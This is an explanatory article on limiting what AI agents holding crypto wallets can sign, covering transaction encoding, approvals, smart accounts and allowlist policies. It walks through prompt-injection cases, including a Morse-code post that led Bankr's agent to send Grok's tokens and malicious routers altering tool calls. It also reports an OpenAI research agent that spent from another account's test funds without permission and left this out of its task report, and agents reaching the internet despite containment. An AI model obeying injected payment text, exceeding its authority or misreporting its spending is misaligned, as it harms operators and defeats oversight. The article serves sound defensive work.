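# Limiting what an AI agent with a wallet can do

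## How an AI agent spends money, and how text can redirect it

An AI agent with a wallet is a program in which a large language model chooses payments or trades and other software carries them out on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The model processes a request in ordinary language, looks up information and proposes a transaction. The transaction is signed with a cryptographic key, and the network executes it. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of such systems, reserves the term "autonomous financial agent" for software that holds assets or payment credentials, plans and executes transactions, needs no human approval for each one, and interacts with outside systems. The survey also sorts agents by autonomy, from those that only give advice to those for which people set goals and constraints but don't review individual payments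 before they go out.

A trading agent might hold 10,000 USDC, a token whose issuer redeems it for one US dollar. The operator, the firm that runs the agent and owns the money, lets it do only two things. It may swap between USDC and ether, Ethereum's own currency, in one pool on the exchange Uniswap, and it may deposit USDC in one lending vault, a contract that gathers deposits and lends them out for interest. The mandate is everything the operator approved: these two permissions, the chain, the maximum amount and the time window.

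### From request to settlement

Suppose the operator asks the agent to move 1,000 USDC into ether. The model produces only text. The software around it treats text in a certain format as a tool call, a request to run a named function with given inputs. Base's *Uniswap Plugin*, a set of instructions for agents that trade on the Base network, lists the calls in order. The agent fetches the wallet's address and converts the amount into the token's smallest units, so 1,000 USDC becomes 1,000,000,000. It checks with Uniswap's servers whether the exchange has permission to take that much USDC from the wallet, then requests a price quote, then the swap. The servers return an unsigned transaction containing a target address, an amount of ether and a long string of hexadecimal data.

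The agent passes this to the wallet. In Base's version, a person reviews the transaction at an approval link, and the instructions forbid the agent from approving anything unless the user explicitly asks. A fully autonomous agent has no human reviewer. The only check before signing, if there is one, is a policy engine, which is software outside the model that checks each requested transaction against fixed rules.

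The transaction is then signed with the account's private key, which proves to the whole network that someone with the key authorised exactly this transaction. The wallet software broadcasts it to the network, where it joins a pool of pending transactions until a validator (one of the computers that add blocks to the chain) includes it in a block. According to *Transactions*, a page of Ethereum's developer documentation, the block later becomes "justified" and then "finalized", after which only an attack on the network costing many billions of dollars could change it.

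### What the transaction contains

A transaction's "to" field holds the target, which may be a person's account or a contract (a program stored on the chain). The "value" field holds the amount of ether to send. A counter called the nonce prevents anyone from replaying an old transaction, and the gas fields cap the fee. If the target is a contract, the first four bytes of the "data" field select the function to run, and the rest are that function's arguments.

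*Transactions* decodes a real example. The first four bytes, a9059cbb in hexadecimal, select "transfer", a function that takes the payee's address and an amount. The amount here, 3b0559f4 in hexadecimal, is 990,206,452, which is about 990 tokens if the token has six decimal places, as USDC does.

When a wallet sends USDC, the transaction's "to" field holds the address of the USDC contract rather than the payee's, and "value" is normally zero. A check of only those two fields could not distinguish a transfer of all 10,000 USDC to a stranger from a transfer back to the operator. A person who approves the raw data also cannot easily tell who will get the money, a problem wallet developers call blind signing. Some wallets now translate the data into a readable sentence before asking for approval.

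Both actions in the example carry the same risk, because the proceeds can go to an address other than the wallet that pays. In Uniswap's developer guide *Single Swaps*, the arguments of a swap include the two tokens, the amount going in, the minimum amount coming out and a recipient for the proceeds. If the minimum is zero, the wallet will accept any price, which Uniswap describes as a significant risk in production. Vaults that follow the *ERC-4626 Tokenized Vault Standard* issue shares in return for a deposit, and the depositor can name anyone as the receiver of those shares.

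| Step | Contract called | Function | Argument that decides who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let another contract take USDC | USDC token | approve | spender |
| Swap USDC for ether | exchange router | exactInputSingle | recipient |
| Deposit in the vault | lending vault | deposit | receiver of the shares |
| Take money out of the vault | lending vault | withdraw or redeem | receiver of the funds |
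| Pay someone directly | USDC token | transfer | payee |

To carry out its mandate, the agent needs only the calls in the first three rows, with the exchange or the vault as spender and the operator's own wallet as recipient. A call to the right contract and function can still give the money away if the address in the last column is wrong.

### Token approvals

The first row is there because an exchange cannot move tokens out of a wallet until the holder grants it a token approval. An approval, also called an allowance, gives another address a standing right to move a token out of the wallet, up to a stated amount. The holder grants it with the "approve" function defined in *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015), the standard that most Ethereum tokens follow. The approved address can then withdraw repeatedly with "transferFrom" until it reaches the limit. A new approval for the same address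 overwrites the old one.

If the agent approves the exchange for 10,000 USDC but swaps only 1,000, the exchange's contract can still take the other 9,000. Approving exactly 1,000 would leave no allowance after the swap. The ERC-20 standard sets no expiry date for approvals. Ethereum's *Temporary Approval Extension for ERC-20* proposes approvals that last a single transaction, on the grounds that users often need an approval only once and commonly leave it in place afterwards. Large approvals are also convenient because they save a transaction on each later trade they cover. In a routine documented by the wallet vendor Cobo, the agent reads the existing allowance and skips the approval step if the allowance is already large enough.

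An approval moves no money when it executes. The balance stays at 10,000 USDC, so a monitor that watches only balances won't detect the approval. If the approved address belongs to a thief, the thief can take the approved tokens at any later time. Some tokens also accept an approval as a signed message, without a transaction from the holder.

### Ordinary accounts and smart accounts

An ordinary Ethereum account (an "externally owned account") has a private key, which is a random number of 64 hexadecimal digits. *Ethereum accounts*, another page of the developer documentation, says "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys". The funds are entries on the ledger, and whoever has the key can move them.

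The private key that an agent uses to sign a swap of 1,000 USDC can also sign a transfer of 10,000 USDC to anyone, and the network will treat both as valid. The agent's mandate therefore exists only as text in the model's instructions or in whatever software the operator puts in front of the key. For this reason, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, calls the plain private-key model a poor fit for autonomous agents and argues that they need delegated authority instead.

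A smart account is a wallet that is itself a contract. It has no private key, and its code determines which requests it carries out. So the operator can set up two keys with different powers. The owner key, which the operator keeps away from the agent, can withdraw funds and change the limits. The agent key can request only what the code permits, which in the example means swaps in one pool and deposits in one vault, with the proceeds and the shares returning to the account. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) credits ERC-4337, a standard for such accounts, with separating the authority to transact from possession of a key.

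Code can enforce only rules that someone can state exactly. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes enforcing spending caps, asset restrictions, approved counterparties and time windows as close to the wallet as possible, and leaving judgements, such as whether an allowed counterparty is also appropriate, to software or people elsewhere. Since a recent Ethereum upgrade, an ordinary account can also run a contract's code. But the account's original private key still works and can replace or remove that code, so the code can't reliably limit an agent that has the key.

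### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from a single sequence of earlier tokens. When an agent runs, its software joins the operator's standing instructions, the current request and the results of earlier tool calls into one sequence. Those results contain a lot of outside content, meaning any text or data that did not come from the operator, such as web pages, emails, price feeds and the names of crypto tokens. Developers can label the parts of the sequence and train the model to give some of them more weight, but the labels are also input to the same prediction.

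Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types the text to the model, for example in a chat window where a trading agent takes questions from the public. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the agent and writes the text somewhere the agent will later read it. Indirect injection is the main concern for an agent that takes requests only from its operator.

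Telephone networks once had a version of this problem. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) recounts that they carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could whistle commands into the network. The fix, which became standard in the 1980s, was to send the commands on a separate channel. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands into a field meant for data.

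In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. He accepts that they look alike, but a programmer can prevent SQL injection by telling the database engine which part of a query is data, and the engine will then never run that part as a command. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", so a complete fix of that kind may never exist. He prefers an older term from computer security, the confused deputy, which means a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and says designers should assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. On that assumption, an attacker could use the trading agent's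 tools to move money.

Mao and colleagues list many places where attackers can put the text, including news articles, social media posts, messages from other agents, and data on the blockchain itself, such as token names and transaction memos. Token names are especially easy to use because whoever creates a token chooses its name, and an agent that lists the contents of its wallet may read it. Some agents also store what they read in long-term memory, so a planted sentence can influence decisions in later sessions.

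*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports a small test of two current models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku, each operating a wallet on the same ten tasks. Six of the tasks contained an injection: in an invoice, an offer of free tokens, a promotion for a fake pool, a governance post, a page of documentation and the output of a price-quoting tool. Neither model acted on the injections in the invoice or the pool promotion, and neither paid the bogus fee in the price quote. Both proposed a deposit to the fake bridge (a service for moving funds between chains) that the documentation recommended. Twelve runs with an injection are too few to estimate how often injections succeed, and the researchers had told the agents that they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful than they would be in deployment.

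### Why a wallet raises the stakes

An agent that falls for an injection while summarising web pages writes a bad summary. Algithami describes three differences when the agent's tool is a blockchain transaction. The transaction is final, anyone who has the key can use it, and the environment is hostile by default because anyone who sees a pending transaction can try to profit from it. A bank can often stop or reverse a card payment. On a public chain, the operator has to hope that the token's issuer freezes the funds or that the thief sends them to an exchange that cooperates with the police, and the thief can act before the issuer or the exchange does.

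Redirecting a payment is also easier to profit from than stealing documents, because the attacker has the money as soon as the payment settles and doesn't need to find a buyer. Suppose, for illustration, that an injection works on one agent in a hundred and that each agent holds 10,000 USDC. Each agent that reads the text is then worth 100 USDC to the attacker on average, and posting the text costs almost nothing. A failure rate that would be tolerable in a chatbot can therefore be ruinous in an agent with a wallet.

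### Four causes of loss

Injected instructions are one way the agent can lose the 10,000 USDC. The agent looks up the vault's documentation, reads a planted notice that the vault has moved, and sends the money to the attacker's address. The signature is valid, and the transfer may look like a routine deposit in the agent's own log.

The model can also lose money with no attacker involved. Mao and colleagues point out that an agent may reason correctly about a trade and still produce the wrong transaction, through an encoding mistake or a bad unit conversion. One USDC is a million base units, while one ether is a billion billion, so there is room for error. One extra zero turns a swap of 1,000 USDC into a swap of 10,000. A minimum output left at zero is harder to notice, and it can let a swap go through at a terrible price.

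An agent can exceed its authority without a prompt injection or a mistake. For example, it might find another vault that pays two percentage points more and move the whole balance there. The transaction goes through as planned and may make a profit, but the operator never approved that vault or judged whether it is safe. This can happen only when the agent is technically able to do more than it is authorized to do, which is always the case when it holds the sole key to an ordinary account.

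The last cause is a stolen key. A thief who copies the key from a server, a log file or a developer's laptop can sign transactions without the model, so training the model to distrust web pages does not stop him. A spending cap in a smart account still limits him, provided that he stole the agent key and not the owner key. An injection may also lead to theft by persuading a model to print a key that it can read. Some operators therefore keep the key in a separate signing service and allow the agent only to request signatures. The model then has no key to reveal, but an attacker who can steer it can still request signatures through it.

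## What has gone wrong with agents that control funds

The known losses by AI agents are small compared with other cryptocurrency thefts. In April 2026 alone, according to Bitcoinist (2026), attackers took $280 million from the trading service Drift and $292 million from another service, Kelp. The best-known agent losses that year were each reported as less than half a million dollars. They are useful mainly because enough is public about each one to work out which limit would have prevented it.

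### The Grok and Bankr transfer

Bankr is a trading service that takes orders through posts on the social network X. A user posts an instruction in plain language to swap or send a token, and Bankr's agent builds and broadcasts the transaction. The service automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. One of these wallets belonged to the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. Grok replies publicly to strangers, so a stranger who could get it to post an instruction to Bankr could swap or send the tokens in its wallet.

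Peaster (2025) recounts in *The Bankr $DRB Surge* that on 7 March 2025 a user asked Grok to name a new token and then had the Bankr agent create it. The token, DRB, reached a market value of $38 million within three days, and Grok's wallet earned trading fees as the token's creator. Later on 7 March, a user manipulated Grok into trying to hand over about 4 ETH of those fees. Bankr's developers responded by making their agent ignore Grok entirely. Within a week, the wallet had collected another $600,000.

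The larger theft came on 4 May 2026. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs it. The wallet held a membership token for Bankr's paying users, which gave it broader permission to make transfers. The attacker posted a message containing a payment instruction in Morse code. Grok decoded the message and published the result in plain English, with a tag that alerted Bankr. Bankr's agent then treated Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent three billion DRB to the attacker. The attacker has since deleted the post, so outsiders have only descriptions of it.

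Accounts differ on how the membership token got into the wallet. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found it there, while BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker sent it as a gift. If BeInCrypto is right, a stranger could expand what the wallet was able to do without any action by the person or firm responsible for it.

The sum is also uncertain. CryptoSlate puts it at $155,000 to $200,000 and BeInCrypto at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer, while OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, gives $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. Bankr's founder, who posts as 0xDeployer, later said that 80% of the funds had come back and that the DRB community would discuss the remaining 20%. A group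 called the DRB Task Force disputes that the attacker returned the money freely, saying he offered the 80% only after community members had identified him.

The main fault was in Bankr's service, which accepted a chatbot's public text as authorization to spend. Bankr blamed a prompt injection against Grok, but Grok only had to translate a puzzle and publish the answer, which is ordinary work for a chatbot. The reply was harmless until Bankr's agent acted on it, so training Grok to resist injections might not have prevented the loss.

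The block from 2025 would have stopped the transfer, but according to 0xDeployer, the developers did not carry it over when they rewrote the software for the latest version of the agent. Even when it worked, the block covered only one known source of bad orders. An allowlist of recipients, enforced outside the model, would have prevented a transfer to the attacker's address whatever Grok wrote, and a daily spending cap would have reduced the loss.

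CryptoSlate notes that Bankr's documentation already described recipient allowlists and a read-only mode. But someone has to switch these controls on, and 0xDeployer said that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet. After the theft, Bankr added a stronger block on Grok's account and pointed owners to optional controls, including a switch that disables orders sent through replies on X. Optional controls don't protect a wallet that nobody manages, so its default settings are the only limits.

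### The breach of fourteen Bankr wallets

On 19 May 2026, fifteen days after the Grok transfer, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its users' wallets. It halted swaps, transfers and token launches, and promised to repay all losses. Some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet. The Merkle (2026) estimates the total at $170,000 or more. Bitcoinist gives no confirmed total, but reports that three addresses linked to the attacker held a combined $440,000, which may include money from elsewhere.

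The cause is in dispute. Yu Xian, a co-founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, pointed to prompt injection, again through Grok. The Merkle reproduces his post, which cites a reply from Bankr's own bot on X as its source. In that reply, the bot gave the cause as "a social engineering exploit targeting the trust layer between automated agents", meaning Grok and Bankr.

A chatbot's answer is weak evidence about a break-in. The description closely fits the theft of 4 May, and a language model asked about a hack of Bankr could easily have described that one instead. Bankr's explanation of the first theft also counts against the chatbot's version. If Grok's X account controls only Grok's wallet, an order planted in a Grok reply should not affect 14 other wallets. To reach them, the attacker would have needed another flaw in Bankr, as well as a way past the block that Bankr said it had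 just restored.

Other details suggest that the attacker stole private keys. Bitcoinist names one victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, who lost ether but kept his other tokens. He saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that Bankr advised victims to create a new recovery phrase (the words from which a wallet derives its keys) on a clean device, cancel open spending permissions, and scan for malware. Replacing the phrase helps against a thief who has copied the old key, but not against a planted instruction. The advice is only weak evidence of stolen keys, though, because Bankr might have given it as a precaution before knowing the cause.

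If the attacker planted instructions, a policy engine at Bankr that blocked transfers to unknown recipients would have prevented the theft. If the attacker had the private keys, they could have bypassed that check. Only rules in the wallet's own contract that the key could not change would have covered both possibilities.

### Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift

An agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away more than the Grok wallet lost, with no attacker involved. Its developer, Nik Pash, who writes online as pashpashpash, says in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that the cause was neither an exploit nor a prompt injection.

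Pash had given the agent trading tools, an account on X and $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. ForkLog (2026) dates the deposit to 20 February 2026 and quotes the agent's 22 February post about the loss. Between those dates, strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave its wallet five percent of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent also began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who asked for money in replies to its posts.

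Then the agent's session crashed. The name of a tool call had exceeded a 200-character limit, and the model's provider rejected every later request that contained it. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent, normally prompts the model to save important facts to disk before it condenses a long conversation, but the crash bypassed that step. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent relearned its habit of giving tokens away from them, but did not learn that it already owned 52 million tokens.

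A stranger asked for 4 SOL, about $320, for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of the token and checked its balance only after the purchase. It mistook its entire balance of 52 million tokens for what it had just bought and sent it all. Pash valued the gift at $450,000, about 1,500 times what the agent meant to give.

The recipient got much less than that. SolanaFloor reports that he sold the tokens for around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for so large a sale. Publicity later pushed the paper value of the same quantity to almost $550,000. In its own post, the agent put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars and the intended gift at four dollars, so it was still wrong about the size of the gift when it described the mistake.

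A cap on each transfer would have prevented nearly all of the loss. At the same valuation, $300 bought about 35,000 tokens, so a cap of 100,000 would have allowed the usual gifts but blocked a transfer of 52 million. A list of approved recipients would have suited this agent poorly, because Pash allowed it to give money to strangers. The agent's software could also have compared the balance before and after the purchase and sent only the difference. Either limit has to be kept outside the conversation, because a crash can erase anything that exists only there.

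Pash put $50,000 into an agent's wallet and lost nine times that amount. Operators sometimes plan to limit an agent's losses by giving it only a small balance, which works as long as nobody else adds to it. Strangers had added assets to both this wallet and Grok's, and each agent automatically gained the power to spend them.

### Responses altered on the way from the model

An attacker can also change a model's output on its way to the agent, without tampering with the model. Many agents reach their model through an API router, a service that offers models from several companies through a single connection. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how the router receives the agent's request, picks one of its own accounts with the model's provider, forwards the request under that account, passes the response back and records the usage for billing. To do this, the router decrypts the traffic,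 handles every prompt, response and tool call as readable text, and encrypts the traffic again before sending it on.

Suppose the trading agent's model proposes a swap of 1,000 USDC with the operator's wallet as recipient. A malicious router could substitute a different address before passing the response on. The agent's software would run the altered call as if the model had written it, because nothing in the response proves where it came from. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) points out that no model provider enforces a cryptographic check between the customer and the model.

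Researchers tested 428 routers in a study published in April 2026. They bought access to 28 on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and on Shopify storefronts, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into responses. Two used triggers designed to evade detection. Frances (2026), writing for the news site Coinspeaker, says some malicious routers waited for 50 or more calls before acting, so a short trial would not have exposed them.

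Liu and colleagues also sent bait through the routers. Seventeen touched planted login credentials for Amazon's cloud service, and one took ether from an account whose private key the researchers had deliberately exposed. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), a later paper on the same risk, combines the two results and reports that 18 routers abused credentials. Shou also claimed on X that a router had drained $500,000 from a client's wallet. The abstract of Liu and colleagues' study reports only the theft from the researchers' own account, so the $500,000 figure rests on his post.

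Honest routers may be unsafe too, because some pass traffic on to other services or use leaked keys. The researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens of text. They also set up badly secured decoys, which attracted two billion tokens of billed traffic and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent. They counted 401 sessions running in a mode that executes tool calls without asking a person, so a call altered by a router would run immediately.

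Making the model better at resisting injections can't help here, because the router changes the response after the model produces it. The study evaluates three defences that customers can run themselves: a policy gate that blocks anything it cannot approve, software that screens responses for anomalies, and a log whose past entries no one can alter. For a wallet, the gate matters most, because a policy engine that checks the final transaction will reject a stranger's address whether the model, a web page or a router put it there. Screening is less dependable because an attacker can imitate normal responses, and a log only helps after the loss. Operators can also connect directly to the model's provider, and either way should keep private keys out of the text they send to a model.

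### OpenAI's test-wallet incident

Limits on an agent's wallet do not stop it from spending from other accounts. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident from 26 June in which one of its research models was updating a prototype trading app. The work included publishing contracts on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum that charges fees in a currency with no market value. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that OpenAI had given the model neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend from any account it found. When the model could not get free test currency, it gained access to someone else's account and paid the fees from there.

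In its recorded reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, then treated the spending as acceptable because the currency was worthless. The final report on the task omitted the spending. OpenAI found it only on 25 September, in an audit of earlier runs, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). OpenAI said the lesson was that a model may decide for itself that spending is harmless and treat that as a reason not to ask the owner.

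Nobody lost real money, but the model spent funds despite an authorised budget of zero. If OpenAI had given it a smart account with strict rules, those rules would have applied only to that account. An operator therefore also has to restrict what else the agent's software can reach, including the open internet, other people's credentials and any tool that can sign transactions with an arbitrary key. OpenAI has since added protections against live internet access in similar tests, along with monitoring that alerts security staff if a model gets online without permission. The omission in the task report is a reason to check what an agent reports spending against the public ledger. The check has to cover addresses other than the operator's, because the operator's wallet would have shown nothing in this case.

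### The cases by cause

| Cause | Case | Reported loss | Limit that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | Grok and Bankr, 4 May 2026 | $150,000–200,000, about 80% of it returned | recipient allowlist and spending cap, on by default |
| Disputed: injection or stolen keys | 14 Bankr wallets, 19 May 2026 | at least $170,000 by one estimate | rules in the wallet's own contract |
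| Agent's mistake | Lobstar Wilde, 22 February 2026 | about $450,000 on paper; recipient sold for about $40,000 | cap on each transfer |
| Altered tool calls | 9 of 428 routers, April 2026 study | none stated | policy engine that checks the final transaction |
| Stolen key | 1 of the same 428 routers | ether from a researchers' account | keeping keys out of model traffic |
| Agent exceeded its authority | OpenAI test wallet, 26 June 2026 | test currency with no market value | no access to outside networks or credentials |

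These cases can't show how often agents lose money. That would require knowing how many agents control funds, how much they hold and how many losses go unreported. A company whose private trading agent makes a bad payment has little reason to announce it, whereas Lobstar Wilde had thousands of followers on X and Grok made its mistake in public. Even OpenAI didn't know about its incident for three months. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* (2026) notes that OpenAI warned that an earlier set of disclosures was not meant to indicate how often its models misbehave.

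The cases also don't show which cause is most common. A chatbot that obeys a message in Morse code is more newsworthy than an agent that accepts a poor price on every trade, though the poor prices could cost more in total. Key theft is also easy to undercount, because a report may describe it as an ordinary wallet hack without mentioning that an agent used the key.

The router study does allow a rate to be calculated, since 9 of the 428 routers tested, or about 2%, were malicious. But the researchers drew their sample from online marketplaces and public communities, so the rate is weak evidence about the large commercial routers that many companies use. It is also a share of routers rather than of requests, and one popular malicious router could affect more agents than eight obscure ones. The rate may be too low even for the sample, because a router that attacks only a particular kind of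 customer can pass every test the researchers run.

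## Limiting what the agent's key can sign

Each theft described above needed a valid signature, whether the attacker tricked a chatbot or copied a key. An invented address or an altered tool call also needs one before the operator can lose money. The signature is therefore a good place for a hard limit. If a separate component decides what the key signs and never reads the text given to the model, the operator doesn't have to foresee which text will fool the model.

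### Treating the model as untrusted

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues make the general case for this in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026, since revised), arguing that designers should treat the model inside an agent as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the system around it.

The idea comes from operating systems, which have long run programs that may be faulty or malicious. A reference monitor, a small component outside the program, checks each requested action against a policy before it happens. This works only if the program cannot act without passing the check, a requirement security researchers call complete mediation. The policy should also give the program only the permissions its task requires, which is the principle of least privilege.

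Christodorescu and colleagues accept that training a model to resist attacks can substantially reduce how many succeed. But a model's behaviour can vary between runs, and even a model that always gives the same answer to the same input may do something prohibited when an attacker changes the input. A guard model that inspects the first model's actions has the same weakness, since an attacker can write text for it as well. Christodorescu and colleagues cite work in which attacks optimised separately against a model and its guard got past both.

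If an operator removes an action from a fixed list of permitted actions, everything already forbidden stays forbidden, assuming the software enforces the list correctly. Retraining a model to resist one attack doesn't guarantee that it will still resist others. People can also read a fixed rule and explain why it blocked a payment.

The approach is hard to apply to agents in general because they visit arbitrary websites and combine tools as they go, and because a policy such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on context that no formal language captures well. Christodorescu and colleagues list translating such policies into enforceable rules as an open research problem. The approach is much easier to apply to a wallet. However the agent reaches a decision, it can move the operator's funds only through a signed transaction or message, and checking whether a recipient's address is on a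 list doesn't require interpreting context.

The evidence is an analysis of how the principles could have prevented eleven real attacks on agents. Such an analysis can show that a rule could have stopped an attack, but not that an operator would have written the rule in time.

During training and evaluation runs, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to have no open internet access, but they could reach a shared service for downloading software packages, and that service could make outside requests for them. Some critics think a capable enough agent will break out of any system built to contain it, and they could cite this incident. Christodorescu and colleagues reply that it was a case of incomplete mediation and doesn't prove that containment is impossible. Their reply is not entirely convincing, because one can describe almost any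 escape afterwards as a path that somebody forgot to check. For a wallet, though, the list of paths is short enough to check in full: every key the agent can use and every kind of request the signing software accepts.

### What an allowlist can check

An allowlist specifies what the agent may do, and the policy engine blocks everything else. Cobo's *Pact policies and completion conditions* documents most of the rules such a list can contain. Cobo uses "pact" to mean a set of permissions that ends when specified conditions are met.

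The first two rules name the chain and the contract. The contract rule needs the chain rule because the same address on another chain may hold different code or none. The contract rule checks the transaction's "to" field, which in a USDC transfer is the token contract, not the payee. Coinbase, whose developer wallets have a similar engine, calls this field the recipient address, which could mislead an operator.

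The next rule names the function. In Cobo's format this rule is optional, and leaving it out permits every function on the contract, including "transfer" on the USDC contract.

Argument rules also check the function's inputs. The operator supplies a description of the inputs, and the engine decodes them and compares each one with a fixed value, a list or a range. Turnkey, a company that holds keys for other firms, recommends rules that refer to arguments by name, because a rule that reads fixed byte positions can stop working without warning if the contract's encoding changes.

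Some engines can't check every type of argument. According to Coinbase's documentation, its argument check works only on simple types such as numbers and addresses. Uniswap's "exactInputSingle" takes all its inputs as one compound argument, so such a check could not read the recipient inside it. An operator should test whether the engine can check the recipient before relying on a rule about recipients.

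A recipient rule is an argument rule on the input that determines who benefits. Cobo offers a ready-made one for plain transfers, but the operator has to write one for a swap or a vault deposit. Recipient rules are easy to leave out. A sample policy from Coinbase accepts transfers of up to 10,000 USDC (10,000,000,000 base units) but does not restrict the recipient. The sample illustrates an amount limit, but an operator who copied it would let the example agent send its whole balance to a stranger in one transfer.

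In Cobo's rules for contract calls, the plain amount limit applies to the chain's own currency, such as ether. A USDC swap normally sends no ether, so capping one requires a limit on the swap's input argument or a limit in dollars. Dollar limits work only for tokens with price data.

A limit per transaction doesn't stop an agent from making a hundred small payments, so operators add a limit per period. Cobo's limits cover rolling windows from one hour to 30 days. A rolling window is safer than a daily allowance that resets at midnight, because an agent could spend that whole allowance at 23:59 and again at 00:01. Engines differ in what they count toward the limit. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* explains that swapping $10 of USDC to ether and then swapping the ether to another token counts as $20. Such a cap limits how much a trading agent can trade, as well as how much it can lose. MetaMask's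 total leaves out signed messages that grant spending rights.

Permissions should also expire, to limit how long a stolen agent key or a forgotten permission can be used. Cobo ends a pact after a set time, number of transactions or amount spent, whichever comes first.

### Refusal as the default

Cobo, Coinbase and Turnkey refuse a request that matches no rule. The key-management company Dfns allows everything until the customer adds a rule that blocks all activity. An operator who moves a policy from one vendor to another could easily miss this difference.

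A list of forbidden addresses can't replace refusing to sign by default. Turnkey explains in its guidance on contracts that take over an account's behaviour that an attacker can always deploy a new contract that isn't on the list.

Default refusal also makes policy mistakes less dangerous. When a Turnkey rule refers to a field that a request doesn't have, the engine skips the whole rule. If the rule was meant to allow something, the agent loses a permission and the operator soon notices, but if it was meant to forbid something, another rule may let the request through. Brackets also matter, because Turnkey evaluates "and" and "or" from left to right. Without brackets, "to address A, or to address B and with zero value" requires zero value for both addresses.

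Conflicts between rules are another source of error. At Turnkey and Cobo, a refusal overrides any permission. Coinbase applies the first rule that matches, so a broad permission at the top of the list makes a narrower refusal below it useless.

### A policy for the 10,000 USDC agent

Suppose the example agent, with its one Uniswap pool and one lending vault, has its wallet on the Base network. The operator sets limits of 1,000 USDC per transaction and 3,000 USDC in any 24 hours, for 30 days. Uniswap handles ether here as WETH, an ERC-20 token that represents ether. The allowlist then has four entries.

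| Contract | Function | Conditions on the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| USDC token | approve | spender is the Uniswap router or the vault; amount at most 1,000 USDC |
| WETH token | approve | spender is the Uniswap router; amount at most a fixed ether cap |
| Uniswap router | exactInputSingle | tokens are USDC and WETH, in either direction; fee tier is that of the chosen pool; recipient is the agent's own wallet; input at most 1,000 USDC or the ether cap; minimum output above a set floor |
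| Lending vault | deposit | receiver of the shares is the agent's own wallet; amount at most 1,000 USDC |

All four entries also require the Base network, a "value" field of zero and a date within the 30 days. The daily limit applies to the total going into swaps and deposits. The fee tier is included because Uniswap can have several pools for the same two tokens, with different fees. The engine rejects everything else, including transfers, withdrawals from the vault and requests to sign messages. In this respect the agent key resembles the trade-only keys that exchanges issue.

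Three requests show how the entries work. The first is the swap the operator wants, 1,000 USDC into ether, after an approval for the same amount. The second is a transfer of all 10,000 USDC to a stranger. The third is the same swap with the stranger's address as recipient.

| Check | Swap to own wallet | Transfer to a stranger | Swap to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Base: pass | Base: pass | Base: pass |
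| Contract | Uniswap router: pass | USDC token: pass | Uniswap router: pass |
| Function | exactInputSingle: pass | transfer: **fail** | exactInputSingle: pass |
| Amount | 1,000 USDC: pass | 10,000 USDC: **fail** | 1,000 USDC: pass |
| Recipient | own wallet: pass | stranger: **fail** | stranger: **fail** |
| Decision | sign | refuse | refuse |

The transfer passes the contract check because the operator listed the USDC contract, which the agent needs for approvals. If the operator had listed it without naming a function, a transfer of 1,000 USDC would have failed only the recipient check.

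The third request differs from the first in one argument, and only the recipient rule stops it. Without that rule, an attacker could take 1,000 USDC per swap, up to 3,000 USDC per day, and empty the wallet on the fourth day without breaking any limit.

Some published examples leave this gap open. Cobo's sample policy for Uniswap on Base checks the chain and the contract and allows five calls a day. It doesn't restrict the function or the recipient, so it would allow the third request. Cobo's *AI-specific risks* calls narrow contract allowlists the primary defence against prompt injection, on the grounds that an attack succeeds only if the malicious destination is already on the list. That is correct for the contract the agent calls, but in the third request that contract is legitimate and the malicious destination is in an argument.

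Batch functions can hide the recipient as well. Some exchange contracts accept a list of encoded calls in one transaction, and a rule that checks only the outer function misses the calls inside it. Turnkey describes a similar gap on the Solana blockchain, where its engine detects top-level transfers in a transaction but not transfers that other programs make during it. The policy above therefore leaves out the router's batch functions. If an exchange's servers return a batch call by default, the operator has to build the simpler transaction instead.

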